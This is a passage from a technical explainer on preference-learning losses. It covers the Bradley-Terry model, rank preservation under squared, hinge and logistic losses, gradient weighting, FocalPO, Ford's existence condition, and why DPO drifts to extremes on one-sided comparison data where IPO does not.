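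For the squared loss, the best values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.69, and 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8. The average squared loss on a pair is (z − (2p − 1))² plus a constant, so if all three pairs are equally common, the fit is an ordinary least-squares compromise:

| Pair | True p | Best z on its own | Fitted z | p read from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.682 |
| B over C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.682 |
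| A over C | 0.845 | 0.69 | 0.726 | 0.863 |

Tang and colleagues describe this compromise for pairs whose responses are drawn independently from the same pool. The squared loss then scores each response by its average probability of beating a response from the pool, up to a constant. For (z − 1)², the score is twice that average. In the example, A's average is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.845)/3 = 0.682, counting an even chance against itself, and B's is 0.5, so A's score is 0.363 higher than B's. The gap depends on which rivals are in the pool, even when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

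Nishimori and colleagues write that the squared loss allows exact recovery of the reward. This is true when the prediction for each pair can be fitted independently, but under the Bradley-Terry model it is false when each item must have a single score.

The logistic loss has no general advantage here, because it too relies on people choosing according to the rule it assumes. Suppose people chose according to a linear rule, p = (1 + score difference)/2, and the true score differences were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities would then be 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The squared loss would recover them exactly, while the logistic fit would return 0.725, 0.725 and 0.875.

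### When a calibrated loss gets the order wrong

Nishimori and colleagues also claim that the minimiser of any classification-calibrated loss is rank-preserving. They assume that, for every pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher true reward, and that every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, so its minimiser should be rank-preserving under these assumptions.

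Suppose three responses have Bradley-Terry probabilities of 0.51 for A over B, 0.90 for B over C and 0.904 for A over C, and people judge each pair equally often. For each pair alone, the hinge loss is lowest when the preferred response scores 1 higher. The three pairs can't all have that difference, because if A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, then A scores 2 above C. The total loss is lowest when B scores exactly 1 above C and A scores the same as B.

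Raising A by a small amount ε lowers the loss on the A–B comparisons by only 0.02ε, because the majority is 51 to 49. It raises the loss on the A–C comparisons by 0.096ε, because A is now more than 1 above C and only the 9.6% of people who choose C add to the loss. Lowering A raises the loss on both pairs. Since the average loss is convex, a similar check of the other directions confirms that the tie is the only minimum. The true reward puts A above B, so the claim is false for the hinge loss.

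The proof misapplies a theorem from Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. The theorem shows that, for a calibrated loss, a classifier whose average loss approaches the lowest possible value also approaches the lowest possible error rate. Both minimums are taken over all functions of the input, which here is a pair, so the classifier can set each pair's z separately. Nishimori and colleagues instead apply the theorem to the lowest loss that a single set of scores can reach. The two loss values are equal only if one set of scores can reach or approach every pair's optimum. In the example, setting each pair's z separately gives a minimum total loss of 1.373, while a single set of scores can't get below 1.393.

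Uneven data can turn the tie into a reversal, and the squared loss is then vulnerable too. Consider four responses, again following the Bradley-Terry model, with probabilities of 0.51 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.9 for C over D. Let people mostly compare B with C, C with D, and A with D, and let each of the other three pairs appear a hundredth as often. The fitted scores, with D set to zero, are:

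| Response | True score | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.43 | 4.43 | 0.99 | 1 |
| B | 4.39 | 4.39 | 1.57 | 2 |
| C | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared and hinge losses both limit how far one comparison can separate two responses. B's lead over D builds up over two comparisons, but A's lead over D has to come almost entirely from one, so both losses score B above A. If the reference model produced almost only A and B, maximising the scores from either loss would make it slightly worse.

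The claim does hold for several losses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses have optimal score differences that add up, so the values for A over B and B over C sum to the value for A over C. The ramp loss is minimised by any z of 1 or more, so spacing the scores at least 1 apart in the right order minimises it for every pair at once. The sigmoid loss approaches its optimum as the scores spread out in that order. Nishimori and colleagues use the ramp and sigmoid losses on language models to protect against mislabelled data, so the error doesn't undermine their main proposal.

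They also test the unhinged loss, 1 − z, which is calibrated but seems to lose the order in their own experiment. The experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, with preferences generated by the Bradley-Terry model using each digit as its reward. With clean labels, the unhinged loss ranked 77.7% of test pairs correctly, compared with 89.8% for the logistic loss. The unhinged loss is a straight line, so nothing stops the scores growing except a clip that kept them between −20 and 20. Under that clip, the loss is lowest when the digits that win more often than they lose, 5 to 9, all score 20 and the rest score −20. Of the 45 pairs of different digits, 25 have one digit from each group and are ranked correctly. The other 20 are ties, which guessing gets right half the time. The expected accuracy is therefore 35 out of 45, or 77.8%, almost exactly what they measured.

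Tang and colleagues state the sign guarantee for models that read both responses together. They conjecture that some of their results carry over in practice to models that give each response a single score, for example when the Bradley-Terry model roughly holds. The hinge example shows that the sign guarantee doesn't carry over for every calibrated loss, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

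### Earlier results on pairwise ranking

Gao and Zhou (2012) had already studied this problem in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, for ranking items that are either positive or negative, such as relevant and irrelevant web pages. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a score puts a random positive item above a random negative one. A loss is consistent with AUC if driving the average loss to its minimum always drives AUC to its maximum.

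Their setting is closely related to preference data. Let ηᵢ be the probability that item i is positive. If exactly one of two items is positive, the odds that it is the first are η₁/(1 − η₁) divided by η₂/(1 − η₂). This is the Bradley-Terry model, with each item's log-odds of being positive as its score.

Gao and Zhou prove that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for consistency. The hinge loss and the absolute loss |1 − z| are counterexamples, because with three items they would require every pair of scores to differ by 1, which is impossible. Gao and Zhou also note that Stéphan Clémençon and colleagues found in 2008 that calibration is sufficient for rules that judge each pair directly instead of scoring each item.

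They show that a loss is consistent with AUC if it is convex, differentiable and never increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic and exponential losses qualify. So does the hinge loss raised to any power above 1, because this smooths its corner. In the example with the 51% majority, the squared hinge loss scores A 0.016 above B, while the ordinary hinge loss scores them equally.

The argument also holds for Bradley-Terry preferences if both responses in each pair come independently from the same pool. Suppose A is truly better than B but its fitted score is no higher. A wins more often than B against any given opponent. Because A's score is no higher, each win pushes it up at least as hard as a win would push B's, and each loss pushes it down no harder. The net push on A's score is therefore greater than the net push on B's. But both must be zero at a minimum of the loss, so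 A's fitted score must be higher than B's. The argument fails for the hinge loss because the push at its corner can take any size within a range.

The condition on pairs holds when both responses are sampled from the same language model for the same prompt. It fails when a dataset pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's. It also fails in the four-response example, where A was compared mostly with D and B mostly with C, and smoothing the hinge's corner wouldn't correct the order there. A loss doesn't need the condition if its optimal score differences for individual pairs add up.

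John Duchi, Lester Mackey and Michael Jordan reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a 2010 paper. According to Gao and Zhou, they studied how to order a query's results using a weighted graph of preferences, and found that the logistic, exponential and hinge losses were all inconsistent even with little noise. This is compatible with the AUC results because in the AUC setting one number per item determines every pair's probability, whereas the weights of a general graph may not fit any set of scores.

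### Loss and link

The link converts z into q, the predicted probability of the observed choice, so the same proper loss can produce different curves in z under different links. The Brier loss, (1 − q)², becomes the Savage loss with a sigmoid link and (1 − z)²/4, a quarter of the squared loss, with the linear link q = (1 + z)/2. The Savage and squared losses therefore penalise probabilities in the same way, up to a constant factor, but correspond to different models of how people choose.

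The same loss curve can also be proper under one link but not another. Under the sigmoid link q = σ(z), the exponential loss exp(−z) equals (1 − q)/q, which isn't proper because, when the true probability p is 0.7, the average loss is lowest at q = 0.60. Under the steeper link q = σ(2z), it equals √((1 − q)/q), which is strictly proper. The choice of link doesn't change training, which uses only the loss as a function of z.

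Convexity also depends on the link. The penalties when a person chooses A and B are ℓ_A(q) and ℓ_B(q), where q is now the predicted probability of A. The standard choice, called the canonical link, sets z equal to ℓ_B(q) − ℓ_A(q), which is the slope G′(q) of the loss's generator, and always makes the loss convex in z. For cross-entropy this gives the sigmoid link and the logistic loss, and for the Brier loss it gives the linear link. Combining the Brier loss with the sigmoid link gives the Savage loss, which isn't convex but still recovers p.

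### Any curve with any choice model

Zhou and colleagues prove a general theorem about this freedom. They start from axioms about human choice that are weaker than the Bradley-Terry model and allow a rater to abstain. Under one axiom, monotonicity, if people prefer response A to B at least as often as A′ to B′, and B to C at least as often as B′ to C′, they must prefer A to C at least as often as A′ to C′. From these axioms they derive that the probability of choosing A over B is F(u(A) − u(B)), where u gives each response a number and F is strictly increasing. F(z) and F(−z) may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of abstaining.

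The loss curve ψ(t) = φ(−t) rises as the scores go further against the person's choice. The theorem is that for any strictly increasing ψ and any admissible F, some strictly proper loss connects them. Designers therefore don't have to justify the curve they pick with a particular model of choice.

The proof constructs the loss, and it's easiest to follow without abstention, where q = F(z) is the predicted probability of A. Set ℓ_B(q) to ψ(z), so it rises with q. Then define ℓ_A by its slope, ℓ_A′(q) = −((1 − q)/q) × ℓ_B′(q). If the true probability is p, the slope of the average penalty works out as

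ℓ_B′(q) × (q − p)/q

This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the only minimum is at q = p. The argument relies on ℓ_B increasing but not on its curvature, so the loss doesn't have to be convex.

The theorem guarantees less for ordinary preference training than it seems to. Its construction matches the curve to ℓ_B, then chooses ℓ_A to make the pair proper. Ordinary training uses the same curve for both outcomes, φ(z) if the person chose A and φ(−z) if they chose B. With the logistic curve and the link σ(2z), for example, the theorem's penalty for a choice of A is exp(−z) − log(1 + exp(−z)), whereas training uses log(1 + exp(−z)). If p = 0.7, training reaches z = 0.847 regardless of the link, and σ(2z) turns this into 0.845 instead of 0.7.

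Using the theorem's own penalties would mean treating a choice of A differently from a choice of B, but which response is called A is arbitrary. The true probability is guaranteed only if the two penalties are mirror images, ℓ_B(q) = ℓ_A(1 − q), as they are for cross-entropy and the Brier loss. The curve then determines the link. From the condition for the best z of a single pair,

F(z) = φ′(−z) / (φ′(z) + φ′(−z))

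and p can be recovered only where this function is strictly increasing.

A non-convex loss that Zhou and colleagues tried recovers how strongly people prefer an answer only up to a limit. It follows the exponential loss until a pair is badly misranked, and then levels off at a ceiling a. By the formula above, F stops rising at a²/(a² + 4), and for any larger majority the best score difference is infinite. This threshold is 96% for a = 10, 90% for a = 6 and 69% for a = 3. Zhou and colleagues trained a small language model with each setting and had another model compare its answers with those from exponential-loss training. The non-convex loss won 44.6% of the comparisons for a = 10, 54.5% for a = 6 and 53.0% for a = 3. These figures are averages over two runs, which is too little evidence to show whether the ceiling helps.

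The squared loss falls outside the theorem because it isn't monotone. It is 0.25 at both z = 0.5 and z = 1.5. Under any strictly increasing link, these values represent different probabilities of the observed choice, and a strictly proper loss must give the higher probability the smaller penalty. The lack of monotonicity never matters for a single free pair, because the fitted z is 2p − 1, which always lies between −1 and 1. It can matter when scores have to add up. In the four-response example, the squared fit puts B 1.57 above D, so a person who chooses B over D adds a loss of 0.32, and moving B closer to D would reduce that loss.

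## How do the losses differ in the gradients they send during training?

The minimum of a loss describes where training would end with unlimited data and computing time. On the way there, training changes the model's parameters in small steps, and the slope of the loss determines how much each comparison contributes to a step. For one comparison, the gradient is

φ′(z) × (the change in z per unit change in each parameter)

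where φ is the loss and z is the score difference. The second factor depends on the model and the two responses but not on the loss, so the slope φ′(z) acts as a weight on the pair. A negative slope means that the step increases z.

In direct training, z starts at zero for every pair. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives a weight of σ(−z) for DPO, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. Other losses also give all pairs the same weight at z = 0. The first step over a whole dataset therefore has the same direction under every loss in the table below, and only its length differs. The weights diverge once z moves away from zero. In the table, q = σ(z) is the probability the model gives to the person's choice.

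| Loss | Slope | z = −4 | z = 0 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −(1 − q) | −0.98 | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| Exponential | −exp(−z) | −54.6 | −1 | −0.02 |
| Hinge | −1 up to z = 1, then 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Squared | 2(z − 1) | −10 | −2 | +6 |
| Squared hinge | 2(z − 1) up to z = 1, then 0 | −10 | −2 | 0 |
| Savage | −2q(1 − q)² | −0.035 | −0.25 | −0.001 |
| Sigmoid | −q(1 − q) | −0.018 | −0.25 | −0.018 |
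| Ramp | −0.5 from −1 to 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

Badly misordered pairs dominate training under the exponential loss. A pair at z = −4 has as much weight as 55 pairs at z = 0, compared with five under the squared loss, two under the logistic loss and one under the hinge loss. Under the Savage loss, a pair at z = −4 has one-seventh the weight of a pair at z = 0, and under the ramp loss it has none.

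The losses also differ on pairs that the model already orders well. Tang and colleagues point out that the logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep increasing z, with a gradient that shrinks as z grows, whereas the hinge loss has zero gradient beyond its margin. The squared loss decreases z once it exceeds 1, so its gradient at z = 4 is as large as at z = −2 but in the opposite direction.

### Why the logistic slope is the prediction error

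The derivative of −log q with respect to q, the predicted probability of the person's choice, is −1/q. Since q is the sigmoid of z, its derivative with respect to z is q(1 − q). Multiplying the two gives −(1 − q), which is the predicted probability minus the 1 that a certain and correct prediction would give. If the model gave the person's choice a probability of 0.73, the comparison gets a weight of 0.27.

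For the Brier loss, (1 − q)², the first rate is −2(1 − q). Multiplying it by q(1 − q) gives the Savage slope in the table, which is the prediction error times 2q(1 − q). This factor is at most one half and falls to 0.035 at z = −4. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) gives the general rule that the slope of any proper loss is the product of the prediction error, the slope of the link's inverse, and the loss's weight function. Cross-entropy's weight function, 1/(q(1 − q)), cancels the slope of the sigmoid, but the Brier loss's weight function is constant, so the sigmoid's slope remains as a factor in the gradient.

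The logistic slope −(1 − q) rises as z rises, so the loss is convex in z. Its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is q(1 − q). The curvature of the Savage loss is 2q(1 − q)²(3q − 1), which is negative when q is below one third (z below −0.69). The Savage slope is steepest at q = 1/3, where it is −0.30, and becomes shallower as the error gets worse.

No convex loss can stop pushing on badly misordered pairs. A convex loss's slope never becomes shallower as z decreases, so if the loss pushes z up at zero, it must push at least as hard on every misordered pair. *Composite Binary Losses* draws a related conclusion for proper losses. Such a loss can't be convex if the link covers every possible score difference, as the sigmoid does, and the weight function shrinks to zero near probabilities of 0 and 1.

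### Step size and flat regions

Gradient descent always reduces a loss if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. For a single z, the logistic loss has a curvature of at most 0.25, so any step size below 8 is safe. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere, which lowers the limit to 1. The exponential loss has no limit that works for all z, because its curvature, exp(−z), grows without bound as z falls. With a step size of 1, the exponential loss moves a pair at z = 0 to 1, but it moves a pair at z = −4 to 50.6. The logistic loss moves the second pair to −3.02.

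Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. This largely removes constant factors between losses, such as the squared loss having eight times the slope of the Savage loss at zero. It doesn't remove differences in how heavily a loss weights pairs in the same batch.

Flat regions cause the opposite problem, because small gradients are slow to correct a misordered pair. With very small steps of a fixed size, the Savage loss takes about seven times as long as the logistic loss to move one pair from z = −4 to 0, and about 170 times as long from −8. Doubling its step size to give the two losses equal slopes at zero halves those figures. The logistic loss is also nearly flat at large positive z, but there the pair is already in the right order.

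How much this matters depends on the pairs' score differences at the start of training. A new reward model usually gives most pairs differences near zero, and direct training starts with differences of exactly zero. The Savage loss is close to its steepest at zero. A pair's difference reaches −4 only if training on other comparisons pushes it there.

### What convexity guarantees

If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, z is linear in the weights, so a loss that is convex in z is also convex in the weights, and any local minimum is global. This applies to a reward model with only its final layer trainable.

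With the Savage loss, training can move away from the minimum if it starts in the wrong place. In a small example, the score is w times a response's length in hundreds of words. One person chose a response 100 words longer than its rival, so the difference in scores is z = w. Another chose one 1,000 words shorter, so z = −10w. The total logistic loss has a single minimum at w = −0.28, and training can reach it from any starting point. The total Savage loss is lowest near w = −0.2, where it is 0.32. But if training starts at w = 0.5, the second pair is at z = −5, where the loss is nearly flat. The first pair's gradient is larger, so w keeps rising and the total loss approaches 1.

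In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1995), Auer, Herbster and Warmuth studied a sigmoid applied to a weighted sum of d inputs. They showed that with squared error, n examples can produce (n/d)^d local minima when d divides n, and they plotted a case with ten examples, two inputs and 25 minima. Minima accumulate because the loss has flat regions, so a new example can create a minimum at a scale where the loss on earlier examples hardly changes. The construction uses graded labels between 0 and 1, whereas a single human choice gives a label of exactly 0 or 1. They also proved that the extra minima disappear if one set of weights fits every label exactly, which is impossible when raters contradict each other. Cross-entropy has only one minimum whether or not such weights exist.

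In a neural network with several trainable layers, z is no longer linear in the parameters, and these guarantees fail even for cross-entropy. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) considers losses that are convex in the network's output, including cross-entropy. It describes the objective as "highly non-convex", and local search is not guaranteed to find a global minimum. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) found bad minima even in small networks. Convexity in z still ensures that a misordered pair keeps its weight in the gradient, but there may be no change to the parameters that fixes the pair without making others worse.

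### Favouring hard pairs or easy ones

Some methods change these weights deliberately. The focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues designed for finding objects in images, multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − q)^γ, where γ is a positive constant, so examples that the model already predicts well count for less. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did the reverse for preference training in *FocalPO*. They cite Angelica Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly at the start, and conclude that training should concentrate on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

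They first wrote the multiplier as (1 − q)^(−γ), but the gradients often became invalid numbers, so they switched to q^γ. They call this an approximation. The two multipliers are quite different, since one never falls below 1 and the other never rises above it, but at z and −z they favour the easier pair by the same ratio. The slope of the final loss is

−(1 − q) × q^γ × (1 + γ log q)

The table compares it with the ordinary focal loss. For a pair where 70% of people agree, the last column gives the prediction that training from z = 0 would converge to.

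| Loss | z = −4 | z = 0 | z = 4 | Prediction when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −0.98 | −0.50 | −0.018 | 0.70 |
| Focal, γ = 1 | −1.04 | −0.42 | −0.0006 | 0.62 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.47 | −0.018 | 0.72 |

Neither modified loss is strictly proper with a sigmoid link. The focal loss makes predictions too cautious and FocalPO makes them slightly too confident, although the FocalPO paper says its loss leads to a smoother distribution.

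At the published setting of γ = 0.05, the weight peaks at about z = −2.2, although the paper also says that pairs with z close to zero get the most weight. A pair at −4 still has more weight than a pair at zero, so FocalPO weakens the logistic loss's emphasis on misordered pairs without reversing it. The slope changes sign below z = −20, so training would push those pairs further in the wrong direction, and the loss falls to zero as z goes to minus infinity. The sign change is harmless at γ = 0.05 because pairs are unlikely to reach z = −20, but at γ = 1 it would happen at z = −0.54.

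Liu, Yu and colleagues trained two models and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adds a fixed margin.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | DPO | 47.5 | 48.2 | 33.1 |
| | SimPO | 47.5 | 53.7 | 33.8 |
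| | FocalPO | 49.8 | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | DPO | 18.6 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| | SimPO | 21.4 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| | FocalPO | 20.1 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard 500, so the standard error of each figure is between one and two points. Only the length-controlled gain over DPO on Llama, 6.5 points, is clearly larger than that. The reweighting also probably had little effect on Mistral. With β at 0.01, z reaches −1 only when the preferred response's log-ratio is 100 below the rejected one's. Even at z = −1, FocalPO reduces a pair's weight by an eighth, compared with 3% at z = 1.

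In a separate test, giving more weight to misordered pairs produced worse results than DPO, while giving more weight to correctly ordered pairs produced better ones. However, the first version used γ = 1 and the second γ = 0.05, so they differed in the strength of the reweighting as well as its direction.

*DA-DPO* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, estimates each pair's difficulty in advance and adjusts β for that pair to reduce overfitting on easy pairs. A larger β increases the pair's initial weight but also makes the weight fade sooner as the model improves on that pair. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) splits a dataset by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trains with the DPO loss on 5,000 pairs from each part. Training on large-gap pairs was faster and led to higher win rates. The paper still argues against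 discarding small-gap pairs, citing earlier work in which filtering out difficult pairs hurt DPO. It instead trains on the easier pairs first.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a pair can be hard for different reasons: the model has made a mistake it could correct, the responses are almost equally good, or the label is wrong. Extra weight helps in the first case, but the slope depends only on z, so pairs with the same z get the same weight in all three cases.

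### How much data each loss needs

Losses with the same minimum can still require different amounts of data to get close to it. With only one pair, the logistic, Savage and exponential losses all give the same estimate of p, the share of people in the data who chose one item over the other. Their estimates differ when several pairs depend on the same parameter, because each loss weights the evidence from those pairs differently.

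Cross-entropy, being maximum likelihood for the Bradley-Terry model, has the lowest variance that a well-behaved estimator can reach as the data grow, provided that the model is correct. Suppose the score is θ times a known feature, and pair i has a feature difference xᵢ and a true preference probability pᵢ. Let vᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and let wᵢ be the factor by which a loss multiplies the prediction error near the true θ. For large samples, the variance of the estimated θ is

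Σ wᵢ²vᵢxᵢ² / (Σ wᵢvᵢxᵢ²)²

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is smallest when every wᵢ is the same, as it is for cross-entropy. For the Savage loss, wᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, and for the exponential loss, it is proportional to 1/√vᵢ.

Cross-entropy's advantage depends on the data. If θ is 1 and half the pairs have a feature difference of 1 (p = 0.73) and half a difference of 4 (p = 0.98), the Savage loss needs 1.93 times as many comparisons as cross-entropy for the same precision, and the exponential loss needs 1.23 times as many. If the probabilities are instead 0.60 and 0.75, the Savage loss needs only 1% more comparisons than cross-entropy. Cross-entropy's efficiency therefore matters mainly when people agree almost unanimously on some pairs. The result also assumes many comparisons per parameter, which a large network doesn't have.

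If the model of how people choose is wrong, the losses converge to different scores, and low variance around the wrong scores may not help. *Composite Binary Losses* constructs two proper losses and two problems, where each loss leads to fewer classification errors than the other on one of the problems. It conjectures that no convex proper loss is best for every problem.

A related argument for cross-entropy uses exp-concavity, a curvature property that allows faster learning rates in some settings. A loss has this property if exp(−α × loss) is concave for some positive α, and a larger α is better. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) shows that log loss allows the largest α among proper losses scaled to the same weight at a probability of one half. At that scale, the largest α is 4 for log loss and 1 for the Brier loss. But these values apply to the loss as a function of the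 predicted probability. As a function of z, the unscaled logistic loss allows an α of at most exp(−B) if z can go as low as −B, which is about 0.02 for B = 4. If z has no lower limit, no positive α works.

### Results from reinforcement learning

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a sharper difference between cross-entropy and squared error. In their simplest setting, a learner sees n situations and the cost, between 0 and 1, of every available action. It fits a function that predicts costs, then chooses the action with the lowest prediction. Let V* be the average cost of the best policy and C a term that grows with the number of actions and candidate functions. With high probability, and up to constant factors, the learner's excess cost over the best policy is at most

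√(C/n) with squared error

√(V* × C/n) + C/n with cross-entropy

If V* is close to zero, cross-entropy's excess cost shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data reduces the bound on it by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

Squared error is slower on some problems. For any n above 400, Wang and colleagues construct a problem where V* is at most 1/n but squared error has an excess cost of at least 1/(32√n) with a probability of at least 0.1. The learner chooses between two cost functions. The true one looks bad because of a single unpredictable outcome in a rare situation, while the other predicts a cost of 1/(4√n) in the common situation, where the true cost is 1/(8n). At n = 10,000, that mistake adds about 0.000006 to the average squared error but about 0.0025 to the average cross-entropy, because squaring shrinks small errors and cross-entropy is much more sensitive to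 errors near zero.

Cross-entropy can have an excess cost of order 1/√n when the best action has a constant cost of one half, even though that action's cost has no variance. Learning the whole distribution of costs by maximum likelihood gives the faster rate in this case. All the upper bounds assume that the candidate models include the true one.

The theorem only partly carries over to comparisons. It applies to guessing which response a person will choose, if we treat a pair as the situation, the two possible guesses as the actions, and a wrong guess as a penalty of 1. V* is then the average share of people in the minority. Cross-entropy has the faster rate if people almost always agree, but with typical splits of 70 to 30, V* is 0.3 and both rates are of order 1/√n. The squared error in the theorem acts on predicted probabilities, so it corresponds to the Brier loss. The theorem doesn't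 cover the hinge loss, the squared loss on z, or a language model that developers then train to maximise the fitted score.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to reward learning but doesn't fill this gap. It starts from numerical rewards instead of choices and compares two methods that use squared error. One fits each reward, and the other fits the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Taking differences removes any error that affects all responses to a prompt equally, but it can increase the variance, and for linear scores neither method is always better. In a test on language model responses, the difference method chose better responses on average once each prompt had at least 64 labelled responses. With 512, it reduced the shortfall from the best available choice by 10% to 24%, depending on which reward model supplied the rewards.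 The paper leaves the Bradley-Terry model with logistic loss to future work.

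## What happens when one response wins every comparison?

For a single pair, the logistic loss is lowest at z = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people in the data who chose response A. If everyone chose A, no finite z minimizes the loss. It falls from 0.127 at z = 2 to 0.018 at z = 4 and 0.0003 at z = 8, approaching zero without reaching it.

The same problem arises across a whole dataset when the comparisons are separable, meaning that some scoring puts the preferred response ahead in every one. Doubling those scores doubles every z, and because every z is positive, the loss on every comparison falls. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite set of scores minimises the cross-entropy. The exponential, Savage and sigmoid losses also keep falling as z grows, so they have no finite minimum on separable data. The hinge and ramp losses reach zero once every z is at least 1,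 and the squared loss has a finite minimum on any dataset.

### Ford's condition

Some scores can become infinite even when the comparisons aren't separable. Suppose A beat B in all ten of their comparisons, B beat C in seven out of ten, and nobody compared A with C. Raising A's score lowers the loss on its comparisons with B and leaves the others unchanged. The fit therefore puts A infinitely far ahead, while B's score settles 0.847 above C's. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* connects this case to quasi-complete separation in logistic regression, where some fitted probabilities equal 1 and the rest don't.

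In 1957 Lester Ford gave the exact condition for a Bradley-Terry fit to be finite and unique. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to each item it has beaten. The fit is finite and unique if and only if every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

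A's score can therefore be finite even if B never beats A. If C beats A once, the arrows form a loop from A to B to C and back to A. A's lead over B then drops from infinity to 2.27, a predicted preference of 0.91, even though B has lost all ten of their comparisons. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, nobody can check Ford's condition until the results are in, so choosing which pairs to compare can make a finite fit more likely but can't guarantee one.

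### Why preference data usually look certain

Preference datasets for language models rarely meet Ford's condition if each response has its own free score. When a prompt has two responses and one label, one response wins the only comparison. Asking a rater to rank several responses doesn't help, because all the resulting comparisons follow the same order. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, and the top response never loses.

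Even with several raters per pair, one response often wins every comparison. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters all choose A 51% of the time (0.8³), and the data are then the same as if everyone preferred A. Ten raters all choose A 11% of the time. If 95% of people prefer A, ten raters all choose it 60% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write that observed preferences of exactly 0 or 1 are "often the case" in real datasets.

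### How an infinite score cancels the penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues based their argument for the squared loss on this problem. As before, the optimal model under the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp(z/β). If 80% of people prefer A, the correct z is log 4, or 1.39. With a very strong penalty, β = 10, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.15, so a model that starts evenly split between the two responses should end up choosing A 53% of the time.

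If the few raters in the data all chose A, the fitted reward gap z is infinite. Then z/β is infinite for every β, and the optimal model never produces B. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it is bounded. A model that always produces A has a KL divergence of log 2 from an evenly split reference model, so the penalty is at most 0.69β, which is too small to offset an infinite reward gap.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to an objective shared by reinforcement learning on a fitted reward and DPO. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, both maximise the average log-odds of beating a rival response, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds rise steeply near certainty, so raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to them as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. IPO instead maximises the average probability of beating a rival, minus the same penalty. That probability can't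 exceed 1, so a large enough β always keeps the model close to the reference.

In the training loss, this becomes the squared loss's finite target, z = 1. Training on a single one-sided pair therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(1/β), or about 1.1 when β = 10.

### Three responses compared once each

To test the argument, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared each pair of three responses once. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. Their model had three adjustable numbers, which a formula turned into the probabilities of the three responses. They trained it with DPO and with IPO for 18,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty, repeating each run with ten random seeds. The DPO model ended up always producing A at every strength, while the IPO model stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong.

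IPO's squared loss pulls all three score differences towards 1, but A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. If each of these two smaller leads is x, the total loss is 2(x − 1)² + (2x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 2/3. The hinge loss is zero once both smaller leads are at least 1, so gradient descent with small steps from equal scores stops when they reach 1. The table shows the resulting probability of A when the reference model gives each response a probability of one third.

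| Loss | A over B, B over C | A over C | A, β = 10 | A, β = 1 | A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | infinite | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.999 |
| Hinge | 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.99995 |

The squared and hinge losses let β control the outcome, but they don't make the model cautious. At β = 0.1, either loss makes the model produce A almost every time from only three comparisons. The finite target is arbitrary, because a single label sets it to 1 whether 51% or 99% of people would agree with that label. The hinge loss has no unique minimum here, since larger leads also give zero loss. Its finite result depends on where training starts and on training stopping when the gradient reaches zero.

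If C had beaten A instead, the three results would have formed a cycle. Ford's condition would then hold, the logistic fit would give all three responses equal scores, and the trained model would stay at the reference. Flipping that one label therefore changes the optimal model from one that never produces two of the responses to one that matches the reference. If the three responses were equally good and raters chose at random, six of the eight possible sets of results would be consistent orders, so DPO's optimum would put all the probability on one response three times out of four.

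DPO's optimum also gives zero probability to a response that loses every comparison. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this case much more common in practice, because most possible responses appear rarely or only once in the data.

### How far training goes

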